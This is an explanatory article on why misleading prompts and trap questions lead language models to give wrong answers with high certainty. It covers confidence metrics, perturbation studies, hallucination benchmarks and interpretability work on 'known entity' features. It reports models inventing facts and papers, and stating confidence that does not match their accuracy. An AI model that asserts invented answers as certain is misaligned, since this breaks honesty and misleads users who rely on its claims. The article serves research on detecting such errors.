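# Why misleading inputs can make language models answer wrongly with confidence

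## What confidence means in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next, then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Such models sometimes present false or invented answers as fact, which researchers call hallucination. There are often signs of doubt: the model's probabilities are spread over many possible continuations, or a second attempt gives a different answer. Sometimes there are no such signs, and inputs designed to mislead can produce these errors. No known study follows one misleading input all the way to a confident wrong answer. The evidence comes from separate experiments, most of them on open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

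The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave an early example in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an article for The Economist. When OpenAI's model GPT-3 was asked when Egypt had been transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, it replied with a date. It should have rejected the question, which has a false premise, an untrue assumption that any direct answer accepts. *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, showed that GPT-3 could reject many nonsense questions when the prompt warned that some were coming. A commenter there reported that the later ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without a warning.

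GPT-3's reply about Egypt was confident in its wording, because it contained no hedge such as "perhaps". Confidence can also mean how much probability the model gave to the date, whether it would have given the same date on a second try, or what number it would have produced if someone had asked how sure it was. These measures can differ, so the wording alone doesn't establish the other three.

### From scores to probabilities

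A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$, in essentially the notation of *ConfTuner* (2025),

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens could begin the reply about Egypt: "2017", "2016", and "I" (as in "I'm sorry, that makes no sense"). Let their logits be 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

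Only the gaps between logits matter, so 104, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities. The effect of the gaps is exponential, so doubling all three logits raises the first probability from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the ranking. Because the probabilities must sum to one, each is relative to the other candidates. The 0.84 is an estimate of how likely the first token is to follow this text, not of how likely it is that Egypt moved. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that nonsense questions are rare in training text. If so, a rejection starts with a much lower probability than other answers and needs strong evidence from the question to become as likely.

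Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy for the three tokens above is about 0.76 bits. An even three-way split would give 1.58 bits, and a single token with probability 1 would give zero. Low entropy therefore means a sharp prediction, but the predicted token may still be wrong.

The software builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again. It can pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, so a higher temperature makes the draws more varied.

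### Four outward measures

*Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Researchers compute it in several ways, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists single-token probabilities, likelihoods of the whole sequence and versions adjusted for length. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used only the first token of the answer, because later tokens tended to get high probability whether or not the answer was right. (After "Miley", the token "Cyrus" is a safe bet.)

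*Agreement among samples* requires asking the model the same question several times with sampling on. Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a refined version, called semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes entropy over the groups. If eight answers out of ten mean one thing and two mean another, semantic entropy is about 0.72 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero, even if the wording differs.

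*Confident wording* is assertive phrasing without hedges. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, treat a response as a series of assertions, each with its own degree of decisiveness. In their example, a reply calls Barack Obama an American politician, which is decisive, and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", which is not. They count wording as faithful when each assertion's decisiveness matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures that confidence by agreement among samples. It reports that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a faithfulness scale where 0.5 means that wording and agreement are unrelated.

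*Stated confidence* is the number or category a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The model produces it by next-token prediction, so the "95" in "Confidence: 95" has its own logits, and no formula links them to the probability of the answer. Reviews of the field often group wording and numbers together as "verbalized" confidence, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) does, but every reply has wording, while a model gives the number only when asked.

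Two of these measures conflict for one of the wrong answers that Simhi and colleagues print. After a preamble in the voice of a child with a big school project, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was asked who wrote the song "The Climb". It answered Miley Cyrus, who recorded the song but did not write it. The answer probability was 0.42, which suggests doubt, but the semantic entropy was zero to fifteen decimal places, which suggests complete certainty. The rest of the probability may have gone to other ways of beginning the same answer. The answer was only a name, so its wording contained no hedge, and the model was not asked to state its confidence as a number.

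Stated confidence differs most from the other measures. On a ten-choice exam benchmark, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found it 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability for the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.086) when comparing stated confidence with sample agreement and with internal signals in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

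A model's stated confidence does not reliably match its decisions about whether to answer. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and separately let them answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer and a two-point penalty for a wrong one. Under that scoring, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

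### Scoring confidence against the truth

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of all the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Take a hypothetical model that gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

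| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Papers often multiply by 100 and report 14 points.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the table scores about 0.58, which is poor.

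The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. Here it is 0.25, the same as if the model's confidence had been 0.5 every time.

Suppose the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.64, its overall accuracy. Its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.23, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would be useless for telling which answers to trust. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On 842 questions where they had every signal, calibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.033 against 0.068). But because it stayed near the average accuracy, it had only half the resolution, the component of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

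A bad ECE can also mislead. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device language model for app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100, with an ECE of 70 points. Because that confidence hardly varied, the ECE mostly reflects how often the model was wrong, which was about seven times in ten. The AUROC of 0.47 is more informative, since it shows that stated confidence didn't help identify which answers were right. Agreement among five samples helped somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions, and by that measure the model was much less confident.

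These results may seem to contradict *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and more hopeful study of models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the answer letters, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on popular misconceptions. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. This estimate, called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. With further training, the models could predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, though these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

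These results don't really contradict each other, because Kadavath and colleagues mostly measured confidence from token probabilities, in a format that helped calibration, while the later audits asked models to state their confidence as a number. Kadavath and colleagues also found that accuracy and calibration both dropped significantly when they replaced an answer option with "none of the above". Their encouraging result may therefore not carry over to questions with a false premise, which also require rejecting every answer on offer.

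### Looking inside the model

All of these measures are outputs. To produce them, the model keeps a vector of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network) transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the current position into logits. An internal confidence signal is a pattern in these vectors, or activations, that predicts or controls one of the output measures.

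- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before any answer existed, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning.
- **Steering.** Here the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations and watches the output. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, extracted directions for high and low confidence and tested where in the model adding them would raise or lower the stated confidence.
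- **Patching.** This replaces activations in one run with those from another. Kumaran and colleagues blotted out the model's view of its own answer, which sent stated confidence to the lowest category, and then restored the original activations one position and one layer at a time to see where the confidence came back.
- **Ablation.** The researcher deletes a component's contribution, or overwrites it with an average over many inputs. If the behaviour suffers, it depended on that component. A weak effect is harder to read, because other parts of the model may have compensated.
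- **Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Any one feature is rarely active, which makes it easier to guess what it stands for. Researchers can then steer or ablate it to check the guess.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The activations after a question also reflect which words it contained, and a probe may be detecting those words instead. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on a standard benchmark, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. In a similar check on factual recall, Ghosh and colleagues found that their early-layer probe did no better than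 word statistics in 9 of 11 cases.

A probe that detects more than vocabulary may still have found information that no later layer uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, but a strong enough push along some direction may change the output even if the model never relies on that direction in ordinary operation. Because both methods can mislead, the best evidence comes from several methods that agree.

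### Kinds of misleading input

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to provoke a wrong answer. These inputs differ in where the misleading part is, and they probably don't all work by the same mechanism.

**Trap questions** have no correct direct answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others are ill-posed or leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories to test abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Questions as crude as the one about Egypt mislead models much less than they used to, and *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models handle simple false premises easily. Subtler questions still mislead many models. In 2026, Arena, a model-comparison site, reported results for 88 model configurations on 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. The share of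 replies that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91% across configurations.

**Planted falsehoods** are false statements in an ordinary request, where the user seems to want a piece of work rather than a fact-check. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) gives the example of a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, though the actual release was in 2023. The term also covers false statements in a document or conversation that the model then relies on.

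**Social pressure** comes from the user rather than the facts, as when a user insists, claims expertise or expresses disappointment. The MASK benchmark measures whether pressure can make a model assert things it otherwise treats as false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 95.4% honesty rate for that model on MASK and 80.0% on a separate test of false premises. The two tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but resisting pressure clearly does not guarantee that a model will notice a false premise.

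An automated search can find misleading wording without a person working out beforehand what will mislead the model. A program changes words or tokens in the prompt, measures the effect on the model's output, keeps the changes that bring the output closer to the attack's target, and repeats. The target can be a wrong answer or a change in the model's confidence, which some attacks lower instead of raise.

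## Wrong answers given with high certainty

A model may be certain of a wrong answer because its training text contained the mistake, rather than because the input misled it. An experiment on misleading inputs therefore has to start with questions that the model otherwise gets right. Simhi and colleagues designed *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* around this requirement.

The researchers first tested what each model knew, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions. The main models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each tested both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model. After seeing three worked examples, the model answered each question once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling. The researchers kept a question for the next step if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer.

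They then changed the text before the question but not the question itself. One new preamble was the schoolchild's plea for help with a project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. In this second preamble, Alice is smarter, half marks are enough to pass, a guess is better than a blank, and Bob will be the one answering. It also contained deliberate spelling mistakes such as "acheive" and "guss".

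Finally, they kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured how certain it was of its wrong answers. Such errors were uncommon, making up between about 2% and 20% of the known questions, depending on the model, the preamble and the question set. These figures exclude many apparent errors that might have been correct answers in different words.

### What counted as certain

The study used three measures of certainty. The first was the probability of the answer's first token. The second was the gap between the two most likely first tokens, which for the Egypt question would be 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73. The gap adds information when the top probability is middling, because a token at 0.45 is a clear favourite if hundreds of others share the rest, but not if a single rival has 0.44. The third was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, with a separate language model judging which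 answers meant the same thing. The study did not measure confident wording or stated confidence, and the answers were at most ten tokens long.

Each measure gives a continuous score, so the researchers needed a cut-off between certain and uncertain. They chose the one that put the fewest answers on the wrong side:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big( |\{i : h_i > t\}| + |\{j : f_j < t\}| \big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the certainty of the $i$-th wrong answer and $f_j$ is that of the $j$-th correct one. The first term is the number of wrong answers above the cut-off $t$, and the second is the number of correct answers below it. Suppose five wrong answers have certainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and five correct ones have 0.25, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.5 misplaces two answers, the wrong one at 0.9 and the correct one at 0.25, and no cut-off misplaces fewer. With this cut-off, one of the five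 wrong answers counts as certain.

The result depends on how many correct answers are included. With twenty correct answers at each of those five levels, which is closer to the real proportions, a cut-off of 0.5 would misplace 21 answers. The best cut-off would fall to between 0.2 and 0.25, and three in five wrong answers would count as certain. Simhi and colleagues avoided this inflation by sampling equal numbers of wrong and correct answers.

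Their cut-off for high certainty still depends on how certain each model usually is. For base Mistral with the schoolchild preamble, it was a first-token probability of 0.5. They also print an error from base Gemma as an example of high certainty, though its probability was only 0.31.

### How many errors passed

Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above the cut-off, depending on the model, the preamble and the measure. For base Mistral on TriviaQA with the schoolchild preamble, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so instruction tuning was associated with much higher certainty in errors. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave wrong answers with certainty equal to or slightly higher than that of the 9-billion-parameter version.

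These are shares of a small number of errors. With the schoolchild preamble, base Mistral made 691 errors on 19,607 known TriviaQA questions, so a fifth of the errors is about 140 questions, or 0.7% of the known questions.

Some of the printed examples are clear mistakes. Instruction-tuned Mistral named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with a first-token probability of 0.99. Instruction-tuned Llama answered, with a probability of 0.98, that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen, when the right answer is hydrogen chloride.

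But two of the six examples are hard to call errors. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, instruction-tuned Gemma named Molly Parker, who did play her in the 2018 remake. The reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. Asked for the measure of how many species live in an area, base Gemma answered "species richness" at 0.31. That is the standard term in ecology and arguably a better answer than the reference, "biodiversity". Mislabelled answers like these are probably more common among the certain errors than among the rest, because models tend to be more certain when they are right, so the 10 to 40% may be somewhat too high.

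### Whether the certain errors are noise

Certainty and correctness are only loosely related, so a few errors would exceed any certainty cut-off by chance. If chance were the only cause, a different preamble should produce a different set of high-certainty errors. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing the sets from two preambles using Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For base Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27.4%, compared with 3.6% for random subsets of the errors of the same size.

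The random subsets are a weak baseline because a random draw will seldom pick the same question both times, even if the question is hard enough to cause an error under both preambles. Almost any consistent rule for choosing questions would produce more overlap. A stricter comparison in the paper's appendix takes the same number of errors from the bottom of the certainty ranking. For base Llama on TriviaQA, these had an overlap of 17.9%, so most of the difference between 3.6% and 27.4% is not specific to high certainty.

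Even so, the high-certainty errors overlapped more than the least certain ones in all twelve combinations of model and question set. The margin was 3 to 10 percentage points for the base models and 9 to 22 for the instruction-tuned ones. This is good evidence that the instruction-tuned models have a stable group of confident errors, and weaker evidence that the base models do. Some of the stability may come from mislabelled answers, which would also recur across preambles.

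### Separating knowledge from certainty

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), sorted errors by whether the model had the correct answer available and whether it gave the wrong one with high certainty.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

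All the errors in the first study belong in the top row. The follow-up used the same six-attempt test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the three base models gave the right answer all six times for about two thirds of the questions and never for about 30%. On the harder Natural Questions, these proportions were roughly reversed. In each set, the models were right on some attempts and wrong on others for fewer than 6% of the questions.

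To check that this test detects knowledge, the researchers steered the model by changing its activations. Steering adds no facts, so they reasoned that it could only help if the model already contained the correct answer. They averaged the activations for correct answers and for wrong ones, then added the difference between the averages to the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated the two. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on known questions and fewer than 8% of those on unknown ones.

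The difference was consistent across models and prompts, so the two groups of errors are distinct. It is less clear what this shows about the models' knowledge. For each known question, the model had given the right answer six times out of six under another prompt, so that answer probably still ranked near the top, where a small amount of steering could restore it. Steering also failed to correct about four fifths of the errors on known questions.

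*HACK* also used a wider range of prompts. Ten asked for accuracy, ten adopted a persona such as a nervous speaker, one was the Alice and Bob story, and 56 imitated ordinary requests. The models gave wrong answers to 3 to 14% of the questions they knew how to answer. Even an instruction to be accurate could lead to an error. When told to keep its replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision", Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

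Simhi and colleagues call their prompts non-manipulative. A small study gives some support for this description of the ordinary requests, which human raters judged more neutral than jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The description fits the Alice and Bob story less well, because Simhi and colleagues also say the story subtly pressures the model to answer incorrectly. But the story produced only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points more errors than the requests for accuracy.

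Some of the errors may come from having fewer worked examples and not from the preamble's content. The test of knowledge included three worked examples, while all the later prompts had only one.

These experiments show that a model can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one and still be certain, after a change of context that few people would call an attack. They don't measure how a false premise or a planted falsehood affects certainty.

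### How the certainty measure affects the result

With prompts that imitate ordinary requests, 9 to 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain. Much of that range comes from how certainty was measured. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, the share was 39.6% by first-token probability, 42.1% by the gap between the top two tokens, and 20.0% by semantic entropy.

First-token probability depends partly on phrasing. As with "The Climb", a model can look less certain than it is when the same answer could begin in several ways. It can look more certain than it is when several different answers begin with the same token. The researchers skipped uninformative openings such as "The" and "answer", but that doesn't remove either problem. Simhi and colleagues also found in the first study that high-certainty errors tended to begin with shorter tokens, and could not explain why. Semantic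 entropy doesn't depend on the first token alone, so its lower figure is probably safer evidence that the model had settled on a wrong answer. By that measure, a fifth of base Mistral's errors were still made with high certainty.

Different models went wrong on different questions. Where two models both knew the answers, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This counts against mislabelled reference answers as the main explanation, because a bad label should cause every model that gives the better answer to be marked wrong. It also means that anyone who calls a question misleading needs to say which model it misleads.

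### Catching the certain errors

A common defence against hallucination is to make the model abstain when its certainty is low. In the first study, Simhi and colleagues tested this with three measures of certainty: first-token probability, the variety among sampled answers, and predictive entropy, which averages how improbable the sampled answers were. All three missed a substantial share of the errors, and variety among samples performed worst. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because abstaining at low certainty can't prevent errors made with high certainty. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors but would also reject correct answers, since many of those had low certainty too.

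*HACK* compared more methods and scored each by the share of the certain errors that it caught. With $C$ for the set of certain errors on known questions and $M$ for the set of errors that a method catches, this is

$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer or tried to make it more truthful did worst. Filters based on certainty were second worst, although they did well on overall accuracy. Probes did better, and their performance fell only slightly when the test covered only errors made with high certainty. Each probe read the residual stream at the last token in layer 15 and predicted whether the answer was wrong.

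The researchers also trained a dedicated probe, raising the share of high-certainty errors in its training examples to 65%. It beat the existing methods by 1 to 5%, a small gain for training aimed directly at the problem. Probes trained on errors under one group of prompts and tested on another had accuracy within about 5 points of probes trained on the target group. So the activations contain some sign of these errors that doesn't depend on the preamble, even when the output looks certain.

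### Frontier models

Nobody has published the same experiment on the largest commercial models, and their developers rarely let outsiders see the models' activations. A simpler approach is to use benchmarks to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it was free to decline.

The most detailed figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models work without search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

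With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of replies in these four classes, the benchmark has two main scores besides plain accuracy:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate counts only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 80% means that it gave a wrong answer to 80% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the other 20%. The table converts the published scores into shares of all questions. The 2025 rows come from Jackson and colleagues, the spring 2026 rows from later results by Artificial Analysis, and the October 2026 rows from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, quotes the hallucination rates in the spring rows.

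| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

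Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, but it gave wrong answers to roughly two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. The tendency to guess can also change while knowledge stays about the same. In results that Artificial Analysis published in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55%. Their net scores, which subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, were 16 and 33, so wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%.

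A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions, as long as it declines nearly all the ones it can't answer. The lowest rate in a September 2026 listing by Artificial Analysis was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

Developers have found similar results in their own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly on 100Q-Hard, an internal Anthropic set of difficult factual questions, and was unsure on 12.9%. It answered the remaining 27% wrongly, which is about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

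None of these figures directly measures certainty. A model that answers after being told to abstain unless confident is acting as if it were confident, but it may have given its answer a low probability. The questions also contain nothing misleading, and the tests don't check whether the model would have answered correctly under another prompt. Many of the errors probably belong in the bottom row of the *HACK* grid, which covers cases where the model doesn't know the correct answer.

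## How recognising a name switches off "I don't know"

Models decline some questions and give wrong answers to others that they know just as little about. This may depend partly on whether the question contains a familiar name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a mechanism of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They propose that the model declines to answer by default and that recognising a name suppresses this default. This can happen even if the model lacks the fact that the user wants.

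### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues began with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without formatting it as a conversation, it continued with "pickleball". That is reasonable for a text predictor, since a sport almost always follows such words. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers attribute the difference to fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

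They then traced which features raised or lowered which others, and arrived at this sequence:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. The same features are active when the model questions a premise or reports that it lacks information, and they push the reply towards "I apologize".
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Part of their input comes from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to be on unless something turns them off.
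3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the reply begins with an answer.

For Batkin, the process stopped at the second step. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan supported that answer, as did a general pathway that favours naming some sport whenever the question is about sport. This pathway was also active for Batkin, but the tendency to decline outweighed it.

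The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

A simplified way to write the circuit is

$$c = d + u - k$$

where $c$ is the push towards declining, $d$ is the default from the chat format, $u$ is the contribution of the "unknown name" features and $k$ is the suppression by the "known" features. The model declines if $c$ is high enough. No term represents whether the model has the particular fact in question. (The "known answer" features may depend on the question as well as the name, but the input that the researchers traced came from features for Michael Jordan.)

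### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues found a natural error that fits this description. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The model declined to answer when they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

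Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers substantially suppressed these features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated them in the Batson question, the model invented a paper, and stronger activation had a stronger effect.

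Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That is slightly too narrow for the Karpathy example, because the model evidently connected him with deep learning. Recognising his name explains why the model offered a title at all, and the association with deep learning can explain why it chose that one.

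The reply was worded confidently, introducing the title as "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy" with no hedge. The interventions concern whether the model answers or declines, so they don't show how it would have rated its confidence if asked.

### Limits of the tracing method

The researchers traced these steps in a replacement model rather than in the original. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. A network with 30 million features replaces the MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what those layers compute. Uninterpretable error terms make up the difference between the two models. The attention patterns are copied from the original, and the method does not explain them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain them.

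Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, but don't claim that it is general. The explanation of misfires rests mainly on the Karpathy question.

The interventions are better evidence because the researchers made them in the original model, but not all of them worked as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

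### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in open models. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest.

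They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they compared how often the feature was active on known and unknown entities:

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$$

A hypothetical feature that is active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 for players. If it scores only 0.3 for cities, it probably detects something about players rather than familiarity in general. The researchers therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the best one, after excluding any that were often active on random text. They found the "unknown" feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

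Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.067) between the features' activity and the probability of the token in ordinary web text. They checked this because familiar names are easier to predict, so the features might just respond to predictability. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" feature was active on these much more often than the "known" one, as the table shows.

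| Model | "Known" feature active on new songs | "Unknown" feature active on new songs | "Known" steering raised attention to the name | "Unknown" steering lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 10 of 10 tests | 9 of 10 tests |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 10 of 10 tests | 1 of 10 tests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 7 of 10 tests | 10 of 10 tests |

The separation is far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly half of the new songs did not activate the "unknown" feature.

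### Steering in both directions

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect when a model declines to answer by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined some. Adding the "unknown" direction raised the share it declined to nearly 100% for all four entity types, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered the share only slightly, although in one example it caused the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

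These pushes were about twice as long as the activation vector itself, so the usual caution about strong steering applies. The researchers avoided this problem in a further experiment by altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. The model then declined to answer much less often, which is good evidence that it normally uses this direction when it declines.

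The effects were weaker in the other two models, and in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the "known" direction did not reduce declining. The open models therefore support the proposed circuit's claim that signs of unfamiliarity promote declining, but they provide little evidence that signs of familiarity suppress it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the "known" features had a clear effect, but the "unknown name" features could not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

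Stronger steering doesn't always make a model more likely to decline either. Gemma 2 2B at first answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At a steering strength of 200, it replied that it did not have access to such information. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although the dataset contains only basketball players, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name.

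Ferrando and colleagues found the directions using autoencoders trained on the base models, but the directions also affected whether the chat models declined to answer. The ability to recognise names therefore probably comes from the original training, and fine-tuning then connects it to declining. This agrees with the Batkin example, where the same model guessed a sport outside a conversation and declined to answer inside one.

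### Effects on retrieving the fact

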